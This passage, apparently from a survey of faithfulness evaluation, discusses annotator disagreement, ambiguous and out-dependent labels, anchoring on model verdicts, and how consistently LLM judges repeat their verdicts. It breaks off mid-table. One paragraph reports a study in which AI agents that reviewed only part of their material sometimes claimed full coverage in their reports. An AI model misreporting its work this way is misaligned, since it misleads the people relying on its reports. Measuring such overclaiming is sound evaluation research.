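Some items are borderline, meaning that competent raters can reach different verdicts on them without either making a mistake. Ding and colleagues' VeriGray benchmark gives such items their own labels, so annotators don't have to label them "faithful" or "unfaithful".

Annotators follow a decision tree. They first check whether the sentence states a fact. Sentences that don't, such as "Would you like to learn more?", get their own class. For any other sentence, annotators check whether the document supports it and, if so, how directly. If the document doesn't support it, they check whether the document contradicts it, and they search the web to see whether the document and outside knowledge together would support it. If neither is the case, they label the sentence fabricated.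 If a sentence has several plausible readings, they go through the steps for each one and label the sentence ambiguous if the results differ.

In the definitions, $D$ is the document, $s$ is the sentence and $E$ is world knowledge from outside the document. The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies", and $D \cup E$ means the document and the outside knowledge combined.

| Category | Condition | Example |
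|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \models s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | The summary repeats the date on which fighters shot down a jet |
| Implicitly supported | $D \models s$, but $s$ is not explicitly supported | An article says that Osaka, like the host for 2021, got an athletics championship without a bidding process; the summary adds that 2021 was "not the first time" |
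| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ | The summary credits the fighter Conor McGregor with his opponent's eighth title defence |
| Fabricated | $D \not\models s$, $D \not\models \neg s$ and $D \cup E \not\models s$ | The summary says that a golfer's two holes-in-one tied a record; the record was for five in one day by all players |
| Out-dependent | $D \not\models s$, but $D \cup E \models s$ | The summary turns six green jackets into six Masters wins |
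| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different categories | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year may date the protests (supported) or the move (unsupported) |

In the summary of Jack Nicklaus's career, the article mentions his green jackets but doesn't say what they are for, so the article alone doesn't entail the summary sentence ($D \not\models s$). The sentence does follow once we add the outside knowledge that links the jackets to the Masters ($D \cup E \models s$), which makes it out-dependent. If annotators could choose only "supported" or "unsupported", one who follows golf and one who doesn't would probably give different verdicts, even though both had read the text correctly.

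The definitions still leave some decisions to the annotator. Knowledge of language doesn't count as outside knowledge, but the annotator has to decide which of the two is needed to know that "a green jacket" means a Masters title, since a golf writer may see that as part of the phrase's meaning. Ding and colleagues also have to assume that $D$ and $E$ never conflict, but they do in the case of the misprinted Eiffel Tower leaflet. "The tower opened in 1889" contradicts the leaflet, but outside knowledge supports it, so the sentence would meet the conditions for both "contradicting" and "out-dependent".

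VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. About 74% are faithful and 15% unfaithful. Roughly 9% are out-dependent, meaning that they need outside knowledge to verify, and fewer than 1% are ambiguous. An evaluator who accepts outside knowledge would therefore report an error rate of about 15%, and one who rejects it would report about 24%. The choice matters even more for GPT-5. Ding and colleagues labelled 6% of its sentences unfaithful and 16% out-dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate could be between 6% and 22%, depending on how many of the latter count as errors.

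The documents came from Bao and colleagues' benchmark, so Ding and colleagues could compare some of their labels with the original ones. One passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the original annotators had passed this sentence, but Ding and colleagues call it out-dependent because a reader has to know which year was the 46th. The original annotators had split over a summary's claim about a golfer who supposedly tied a record, with one of four choosing "benign" and two "questionable", but Ding and colleagues consider it a plain error. Agreement among annotators therefore doesn't always show whether a case is borderline.

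The labels in VeriGray are open to argument too. In another passage, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", but the summary says the airspace was Syrian. The original annotators unanimously rejected the summary. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of the word "its", although most readers would probably take that to mean Turkey's. A second annotator reviewed every label, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often two people working independently chose the same category, so it remains unproven that the definitions make annotators more consistent.

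### Sentences with two meanings

Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) define ambiguity more broadly in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*. They call a sentence ambiguous if, given the document, it has several correct interpretations that lead to different verdicts on its faithfulness. In one example, a summary reads that Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after his comments on climate change and after Brexit itself.

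One taxonomy of ambiguities in summaries has 16 types under three main headings. Some sentences rest on an unstated inference, as when an article says that parents rescued a boy from a pit and the summary says they "jumped in". Others use wording that can mean several things, so "fishing boat" may or may not be a fair description of a "converted trawler". The rest lose or change the context of a statement. For example, an article says that medical cannabis works for some conditions but that there is little evidence for others, and the summary says only that there is "limited or no convincing evidence that it works".

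Professional linguists applied this scheme to 770 sentences from the meeting summaries in *TofuEval*. Two annotators judged each sentence, and two experts then reviewed their responses and made the final decision. The experts classed 131 sentences (17%) as ambiguous. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous rose from a kappa of about 0.40 at first to about 0.73 in the final dataset.

The lower figure better reflects how closely trained people agree when they work alone, because the experts had seen the earlier responses. Even professional linguists with a detailed scheme often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. The 17% is far above the share of ambiguous sentences in VeriGray, but Koupaee and colleagues include unstated inferences, many of which Ding and colleagues would call implicitly supported or out-dependent.

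If ambiguity causes disagreement about faithfulness, removing the ambiguous sentences should raise agreement on the rest. Koupaee and colleagues tested this with automated judges and found that removing those sentences brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human labels in every set-up they tried. This is consistent with ambiguity causing the disagreement, but removing sentences that were merely difficult could have had the same effect.

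### Would better guidelines remove the disagreement?

Many disagreements seem to come from vague instructions or hurried work. Bao and colleagues told annotators to keep their verdicts during discussion if they were confident, and agreement still rose sharply, which suggests that many first verdicts were oversights. The annotators for *TofuEval* had to explain in writing why a sentence was wrong, and the researchers used these explanations to remove false alarms. A rule either allowing or forbidding outside knowledge would also settle the case of the green jacket.

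Agreement reached after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between independent annotators who follow a detailed guide, because discussion can talk people into a verdict as well as correct their mistakes. Jang and colleagues had independent annotators follow such a guide. Under its rules, for example, a statement such as "the note does not mention X" is supported if the note really doesn't mention X. When two claims might contradict each other, annotators are to treat different doses of a drug at different times as compatible, and Keppra and levetiracetam as the same drug.

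The two annotators had helped to run the study, so they knew its aims well, but they agreed on only 64% of individual claims (kappa just above 0.4). On the pairs, which had only two possible labels, they agreed 72% of the time (kappa 0.41). They often disagreed even with the guide. It may have helped, but nobody measured agreement without it.

Fiction is especially hard to write rules for. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recent novels to check claims from summaries of them. One claim described a character as torn between protecting a woman and confronting his past. The reader rejected it because the character never makes "any real effort" to confront his past. Subjective judgements like this accounted for about 7% of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed. When the researchers later tested automated judges, they left out claims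 that readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify, because they considered those labels more subjective.

Guidelines can't determine what an ambiguous sentence means, but they can tell annotators what to do with it. The attribution standard of Rashkin and colleagues rejects misleading wording, and a benchmark could extend this to any sentence with an unsupported reading. Annotators who noticed both readings of the sentence about Merkel would then agree to reject it, including those who had understood it as the writer intended. A rule accepting such sentences would improve agreement just as much, even though some readers would come away with a false belief about Trump. A medical team worried about misunderstandings would therefore have good reason to prefer the first rule.

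Some disagreement would therefore remain however careful the annotators were, and a rule would settle it only by convention. How much disagreement is of this kind depends on the definition. About one sentence in ten in VeriGray is out-dependent or ambiguous, and about one in six in the meeting summaries is ambiguous. A benchmark can report such cases separately, as in the paired datasets ClearFacts and GrayFacts.

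### Asking the same person twice

All the coefficients so far compare different people, so they can't show whether two people disagree because they hold different standards or because one of them made a mistake. To find out, researchers can give the same people the same items again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes this as the standard method and notes that it takes extra time and money.

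A small example shows what the second round would add. Suppose two raters choose between two labels, and each departs at random from their own settled view on 10% of the claims. Each will repeat a verdict with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Two raters with identical views would also agree 82% of the time. If they agree on only 70% of the claims, their settled views must differ on some share $x$ of them:

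$$0.82(1-x) + 0.18x = 0.70$$

The solution is about 0.19, so the two raters hold different views on 19% of the claims. Without the second round, the same 70% agreement could come from raters who share every view but each mislabel 18% of the claims by mistake. Better guidelines might help raters whose views differ, while raters who make mistakes would need more time or more votes per claim.

Kim and colleagues came close to such a test for faithfulness. Each reader judged five summaries of the same book, so similar claims came up more than once. To check quality, Kim and colleagues looked at how consistently readers judged claims with the same meaning in the first and last summaries of five books. This is cheaper than a second round of annotation, but the claims differ in wording and readers may remember their earlier verdicts. Neither this check nor the coefficients above measures how often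 people repeat their faithfulness verdicts on identical items after a delay, so there is no human baseline for the repeat agreement of automated judges.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested annotators' consistency on a related task, rating on a five-point scale how similar two responses were in form, in meaning and overall. When annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators agreed less on meaning (rank correlation 0.45) than on form (0.69).

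These results could mean that people have stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. But an average change in points can't be compared directly with a correlation, and ratings that cluster around one value would change little anyway. Judging how similar two responses are is also a different task from judging whether a source supports a claim.

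## When an automated judge contradicts the human label, which is right?

People often disagree about faithfulness, so some human labels must be wrong, yet researchers who test an automated judge usually count every conflict with a label as the judge's mistake. The more accurate the judge, the more likely it is that the label is wrong when the two conflict. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labeling errors. If the judge is wrong on 20% of the items, the label is wrong in 17% of the conflicts. If the judge is wrong on 5%, the label is wrong in half of them, and if the judge is wrong on 2%, in 72%.

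This calculation leaves out borderline cases, and it fails if the judge and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. To find out what the conflicts consist of, someone has to read them.

### Rereading the conflicts

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and about half of the statements were labelled "supported". The researchers had already removed statements that could not be checked in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and statements that closely copied the document.

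Four general language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each gave a verdict on every statement and explained its verdict. At least one model contradicted the human label on 40% of the examples. Three language-model judges then checked the explanations. One checked whether the explanation covered every important part of the statement, one whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and one whether each step was sound. Explanations for 344 examples, just under 20% of the total, passed all three checks.

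Five of the researchers inspected these by hand, two to each example. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable. When neither reviewer saw anything debatable, they treated the original label as wrong if both accepted the reasoning, and the model as wrong if both rejected it. They classed everything else as ambiguous.

The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so the team rechecked 171 of them for mistakes. The final count was 159 ambiguous examples (46%), 117 wrong labels (34%) and 68 model errors (20%).

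These shares apply only to conflicts in which a model gave a convincing explanation. The automated checks had removed about 350 other conflicts, which nobody read. If the models were wrong in all of those, they were wrong in about 60% of the original conflicts, not 20%. The annotators also judged a model's argument rather than reaching their own verdict from the document, which may have made them more likely to accept the argument.

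Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause. A few (2.5%) fitted none of the four types.

| Type of ambiguity | Share | What makes the verdict uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or refers to something indirectly | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document does not |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence is vague or has several meanings | A key term could mean different things in context |
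| Knowledge-level | 20.1% | The reader needs a fact from outside the document | The reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The verdict depends on how exact a number must be | The document says 1000.3 and the statement says 1000 |

The knowledge-level type resembles the out-dependent category in VeriGray.

### What the corrections did to a ranking

Seo and colleagues moved the ambiguous examples into a dataset called GrayFacts. They corrected the wrong labels in the rest and called that dataset ClearFacts. They then ranked nine judges by macro F1 before and after the clean-up. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms and gives the two labels equal weight.

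MiniCheck, the small classifier built to check claims, fell from second place to fifth. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 72.7 to 85.4, and two other general models also overtook MiniCheck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first.

The clean-up was likely to help general models more than MiniCheck. An example could be corrected or removed only if one of the four searching models had contradicted its label. If MiniCheck was right and all four agreed with a wrong label, the label stayed. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but some closely related models remained, such as o1, which was made by OpenAI, as were two of the four. The experiment shows that faulty labels can change a ranking, but it doesn't establish that MiniCheck belongs in fifth place.

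The same selection could explain why o1 scored only 9.4 on GrayFacts when judged by the original labels, although random guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that an example entered GrayFacts only after a strong model had contradicted its label, so other strong models tended to contradict it too.

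Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. This is better evidence that the GrayFacts examples are hard to judge, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

The published counts also imply that most corrections were to statements that the original annotators had marked "unsupported" but the document did support. In the sample from one set of news summaries, the number of unsupported statements fell from 47 to 21, partly because some turned out to be ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples and inspected only a fifth of them.

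### When reviewers can see the judge's reasons

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found errors mainly in the opposite direction. The researchers used two older datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for unsupported information in each summary, give a reason and copy out the first unsupported phrase. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the researchers judged the summary themselves. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

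When both models contradicted the label, these adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases (71%) and 55 of 63 SummEval cases (87%). Taken at face value, these results mean the label is usually wrong when two models both contradict it.

However, the adjudicators could see the original label, both models' reasons and the phrases the models had copied out. They also used their own definitions of hallucination. The combined results from both datasets show how closely the adjudicators' decisions followed the models' flags.

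| Who had found a hallucination | Summaries | Final decision: hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, but not the original label | 44 | 43 |
| One model only | 34 | 29 |
| The original label and one model | 23 | 22 |
| The original label only | 40 | 13 |

The final decision was "hallucination" for 94 of the 101 summaries in which at least one of the two models had pointed to an unsupported phrase, and for 13 of the 40 in which neither had. When only one model had pointed to such a phrase and the human label disagreed with it, the final decision still matched that model's judgement in 29 of 34 cases.

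The models may have found real errors that the original annotators overlooked but that were easy to confirm once pointed out. A highlighted phrase and a fluent objection may also have made harmless paraphrases look wrong. Subbiah and colleagues saw both effects when they showed annotators GPT-4's suggestions. Atasoy and colleagues can't separate the two, because nobody judged the same summaries without seeing the models' reasons.

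The rule for breaking ties also favoured the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a vote among the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. If the two models agreed, one adjudicator's vote was enough to give their label a majority. The adjudicators had initially disagreed on 17 of the 100 SummEval cases, so this rule could have affected several results.

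In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it full marks, so one doubtful expert is enough to have it labelled as a hallucination. Both models disputed 29 of these hallucination labels, and the adjudicators overturned 21. Some of those 21 may have reflected one strict expert rather than a mistake by the majority. The 34 cases in which both models found a hallucination but all three experts had seen nothing wrong are more surprising, and the adjudicators sided with the models in all of them. A blind review of those 34 summaries would be a good test of whether the experts missed real errors.

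### How much of the agreement is anchoring?

People who have just seen an answer tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The TREC 2024 RAG Track, a competition for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, offers a rough way to check for this. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 entries. The judges read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the support as full, partial or none.

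For 22 topics, people judged from scratch and gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 56% of the time. For 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's verdict first and could change it, and agreement was 72%. Chance agreement, calculated from the published label counts, was about the same in both sets (34% and 35%), so kappa was also higher in the second set (0.57, compared with 0.33).

The topics were different, so anchoring may not account for the whole rise. The published figures can rule out a change in the mix of GPT-4o's verdicts as an explanation. The table shows how often people agreed with each kind of verdict.

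| GPT-4o's verdict | People agreed, judging from scratch | People agreed, after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

If people had agreed with each verdict as often as they did when judging from scratch, the mix of verdicts in the second set would have produced 57% agreement. That leaves about 15 percentage points to explain. Some of this may be anchoring, and some may come from differences in topics or annotators between the two sets. Seeing GPT-4o's verdict may also have led people to look again and notice something they would have missed.

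The largest increase was for "partial support", the label with the vaguest boundaries. Anchoring would be expected to have the most effect there, because a person who is unsure has little reason to change the suggested answer. But people still disagreed with GPT-4o after seeing its verdict. They chose "no support" where it had chosen "full support" in 6.3% of cases, compared with 5.9% when they labelled from scratch.

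Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On disagreements from the first set, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31%. On those from the second set, the figures were 52% and 37%. The remaining verdicts matched neither.

This suggests that GPT-4o was right more often than the original judges when the two disagreed, but the new judge still rejected about half of GPT-4o's verdicts. The new judge's verdicts are also only one person's and can't be treated as the truth. The judges seem to have favoured different labels. In the disputed cases, the new judge chose "full support" for half, the original judges chose "no support" for 47%, and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half.

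Human judges and GPT-4o both made some clear mistakes. In one example, a human judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage said exactly that. Thakur and colleagues attribute such errors to careless reading, and suspect that people sometimes accepted unsupported sentences because they already believed them. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage on the right subject that supported nothing in the sentence.

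The re-judging covered only disagreements, so it does not measure anchoring. If people accepted a wrong verdict from GPT-4o, their label agreed with it and nobody re-judged the sentence. A direct test would randomly show or hide the verdict for the same sentences and include some verdicts known to be wrong. The harm from anchoring would be how much more often people chose the wrong answer when they could see the wrong verdict.

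### Errors that no conflict reveals

Reviewing only the items where the judge and the human label disagree misses those where both are wrong in the same way.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) encountered this problem in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for detecting invented citations. An audit against live bibliographic databases showed that some citations labelled as invented referred to real papers. They gave three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 132 citations without their labels. Of the citations, 80 were false ones from documented incidents and 52 referred to real papers but had originally been labelled as invented.

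The majority verdict was right for 78 of the 80 false citations but only 17 of the 52 real papers. If Kim and colleagues had rechecked only the labels that most of the models disputed, 35 of the 52 wrong labels would have remained. Judges on a panel can share errors in the same way.

The test was hard because all 52 papers had already been mislabelled once, so they were probably more difficult than most, and because the researchers counted "uncertain" as "invented". Even so, agreement between three models gave little protection against this kind of mistake, while a database could show whether a paper was real.

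A judge's failure to recognise something is particularly weak evidence that it doesn't exist. In the benchmark's wider tests, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers, nearly all published between 2021 and 2023. It wrongly flagged 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training data.

### Labels that answer a different question

A judge and a label can also contradict each other when both are right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) inserted a false fact into the passages for each of 300 questions. Three models answered from the altered passages, then each judged every answer against the original passages, with no information about what had changed.

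The label recorded whether an answer had repeated the planted error, but the judges had to flag any factual error. One question was about how recent changes by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had affected lease reporting. The answer avoided the planted error but credited the SEC with the effects of a rule that the passages attribute to a different body. One judge, Grok, flagged the mistake, and the benchmark counted the flag as a false alarm.

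A human reviewer examined 25 apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. The published precision, the share of a judge's flags that matched the label, was as low as 78% for some combinations of judge and answering model. Much of that shortfall may arise because the label covers a narrower question than the judge's. But with only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms among flags that contradict the label could still be as high as about 12%, and no second reviewer checked the decisions.

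The definition of an invented citation causes a similar problem. Four of the 14 error types in HALLMARK involve a real work with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on these as false accusations, 16 of the 20 systems changed rank and a different system came first. Machine-learning conferences that screen papers for invented citations disagree about the definition too. ICML's 2026 guidance excludes real papers listed under the wrong venue, but ICLR also counted references with seriously wrong details.

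Inference is harder to judge, because the evaluator has to decide how far a text may go beyond the literal words of its source. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the interpretations, and trained people rated 60 of them.

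In one excerpt, an interviewer says, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and the interpretation describes the interviewer as astonished. People rated the interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but Claude gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". The task was to convey what the speaker meant, so a judge that rejects every inference is applying the wrong standard.

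Claude also made the opposite mistake. For "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", one model wrote that the speaker described extensive experience as an educator. Claude gave this full marks, while people gave it 2.22. The stricter standard that counted against the first interpretation should also have ruled out this one, so a difference in standards can't explain both scores.

Han and colleagues chose these examples because the scores were far apart, so they don't show how common such conflicts are. The human scores combined accuracy with nuance and clarity. Individual raters were only moderately consistent, with intraclass correlations of about 0.5, but averaging three raters' scores raised these to between 0.74 and 0.78.

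### Deciding what a conflict means

A reviewer should compare the judge's instructions with the human annotators' before deciding which judgement is wrong. If one set of instructions asks for any error and the other for a particular error, or if only one allows outside knowledge, the disagreement may not reflect the quality of either judgement.

When the judge and the human answered the same question, the best sign of a label error is evidence that others can check without trusting the judge. Examples are the passage that gives both ages as 19 and a database record for a supposedly invented paper. A persuasive explanation is weaker evidence. In the study by Seo and colleagues, 68 of the 344 explanations that passed every automated check were clearly wrong.

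The judge is probably wrong if its reason misstates the source or ignores part of the sentence, or if it calls something false only because it doesn't recognise it. A case is more likely to be borderline if reviewers have seen all the relevant evidence and still disagree, especially if they can name the interpretation or assumption they disagree on. Disagreement alone doesn't show that a case is borderline, because one reviewer may have missed a line, which is why the study by Seo and colleagues needed a second round of review.

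Blind adjudication would make these distinctions more reliable. At least two reviewers would read the source and the text and record their own verdicts without seeing the label, the judge's verdict or its reasons, so that none of these could anchor them. They would then see the arguments for both sides, without being told which came from a person and which from a model, and could revise their verdicts if they had overlooked something. Including a few arguments known to be false would show how easily a confident explanation misleads them.

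The reviewers should also receive a random sample of items on which the judge and the label agree. Seo and colleagues left 1,405 examples uninspected. If reviewers checked 300 of those at random and found no errors, the error rate among all 1,405 would probably be below 1%, or about 14 examples. If they found errors in 5% of the sample, that would imply about 70 more wrong labels, compared with the 117 found by checking conflicts.

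## Does an automated judge repeat its own verdict?

Some disagreements between a judge and a human label may disappear if someone runs the judge again. Consistency between repeated verdicts is easier to measure for a language model than for a person, who may remember the first verdict.

### Why identical requests can get different verdicts

A general language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

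If the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, one early word choice can change the verdict, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the source is the Eiffel Tower leaflet, which mentions the Champ de Mars, and the claim is "The tower stands in a park". One run might begin "The Champ de Mars is a park" and end with "supported", while another might begin "The leaflet doesn't mention a park" and end with "unsupported".

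Some evaluations also have a model extract the claims before checking them, so two runs may check different lists. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses GPT-4o mini for both steps. It sets the temperature to zero and fixes the random seed, but warns that scores can still fluctuate slightly.

The remaining variation comes partly from the way computers round numbers, which can make a result depend on the order of operations. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Rounding alone doesn't explain why runs differ, because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, a graphics chip gives exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication.

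An automated judge's verdict on the same input can depend on how busy the service is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the resulting tiny differences pass from layer to layer of the model and can eventually change a token.

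Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition for every batch size, but the model then runs more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this change produced identical output in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 62% at first and 34% after another team improved the method. Researchers who use a company's model over the internet can't make the change themselves.

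A trained classifier is less likely to change its verdict when it judges the same text again, because it returns a probability and doesn't sample any text. Rounding can change its verdict only when the probability is almost exactly at the cut-off.

### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges with downloadable weights at a temperature of 0.6. The judges labelled each summary in SummaC, which combines six datasets of summaries, as consistent or inconsistent with its article. They also judged the pairs of conversations in MT-Bench. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across three runs of each judge.

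| Judge | Alpha on SummaC (faithfulness) | Alpha on MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

With two labels, the disagreement expected by chance can't exceed one half, so an alpha of 0.326 means that two runs of Llama disagreed on at most 34% of the summaries. Qwen's alpha of 0.788 means at most 11%. The prompt may have made the verdicts less stable. Judges had to count missing key points as inconsistencies, although a summary that leaves something out can still be faithful, and they had to decide for themselves which points were key.

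The judges also rated, on a five-point scale, how consistent summaries from SummEval were with their articles. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the repeat agreement of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen on these ratings as high, but plot the alphas without giving the values. All three judges were less stable on MT-Bench than on SummaC. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. The alphas for MT-Bench and SummaC are not strictly comparable, because the MT-Bench version counts a tie as only a partial disagreement with a win.

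Newer judges can be much more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge reports by AI agents that had reviewed only part of their material. The judge decided whether each report admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed full coverage. This is close to a faithfulness check because it compares what a report claims with what the agent did. Given the same request eight times for each of 774 reports, the judge returned the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. For 43 of the 69 reports with split verdicts, the split was between not mentioning the gap and claiming full coverage, and a vaguely worded report could reasonably be put in either category.

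A recent model may still change its verdicts between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero through one cloud platform, asking them to compare the general quality of two responses. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

How often a judge repeats its verdict also depends on the items it judges. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used Arena-Hard to compare two models of almost equal quality, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed when the judge ran again with nothing altered. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because changes in one direction largely cancelled those in the other. The instability therefore matters much less for an average score than for a verdict on a single answer.

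### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each judgement far more often. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two responses 50 times and scored each response from 1 to 10 another 50 times. The models judged general quality, not faithfulness or factuality, and Yagubyan deliberately chose responses that were close in quality.

In the comparisons, an average of 13.6% of runs departed from the most common verdict for the question. The instability was concentrated in some questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two responses between runs, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

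Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

With repeated runs treated as raters, the intraclass correlation for individual scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures depend on the responses as well as the judge. Nearly all the responses were good, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real variation in quality to detect. Across both judges, noise made up about 45% of the variance. The same noise would have made up only 17% if the quality of the responses had been twice as spread out.

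Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict from all 50 runs. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs on average, but only three for the stable questions and more than 50 for the unstable ones. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many times a team should repeat a particular judgement, especially for a different task.

### Why a reference answer should help

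Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, found that GPT-3.5-turbo never changed its verdict over five runs of a narrower task at temperature zero. The model received a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and had to reply "true" or "false" with an explanation. It judged 100 answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. Its explanations, however, often cited different facts from run to run.

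A judge's verdict changes when random variation pushes it across a boundary between labels. A ten-point scale has nine boundaries and a true-or-false check has only one, so more answers will lie close to a boundary on the scale. A reference answer also makes most answers clearly right or wrong, whereas a judge scoring quality has no comparable fact to separate a 7 from an 8. For example, if the reference is "Hermann Müller", an answer naming Gustav Stresemann is wrong however the judge begins its explanation.

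Some evidence supports this account. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a judge that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs, verdicts changed only for answers whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off.

Limiting a judge to two labels doesn't by itself make its verdicts stable, as the SummaC results show, and ratings can be stable too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature zero. The difference between the SummaC and HotpotQA results can't be attributed to the reference answer alone, because the judges and temperatures also differed. With only 100 answers, up to about 3% of such verdicts could be unstable without the test detecting any.

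The explanations may also have mattered. When Badshah and Sajjad asked for a verdict without an explanation, 13% of the verdicts changed between runs, and agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.95 to 0.72. This is surprising, since a one-word reply at temperature zero should vary little. Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no similar benefit when they asked Llama to think step by step on SummaC, where its alpha went from 0.326 to 0.322.

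### What a majority vote does

Suppose a judge gives a borderline claim the verdict "supported" on 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. Two runs differ if the first is "supported" and the second "unsupported", or the other way round:

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

So although only 20% of runs depart from the usual verdict, a rerun changes the verdict 32% of the time. These two measures are easy to confuse when comparing studies. Yagubyan's 13.6% is the share of runs that depart from the usual verdict, while the 21.2% in *Behind Aggregate Scores* is how often a rerun changes the verdict.

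With three runs, the majority is "supported" if all three runs or exactly two of them are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

With five runs, the probability is

$$0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.942$$

The benefit depends on how evenly the judge is split.

| "Supported" on a single run | Two runs differ | Majority of three is "supported" | Majority of five is "supported" |
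|---|---|---|---|
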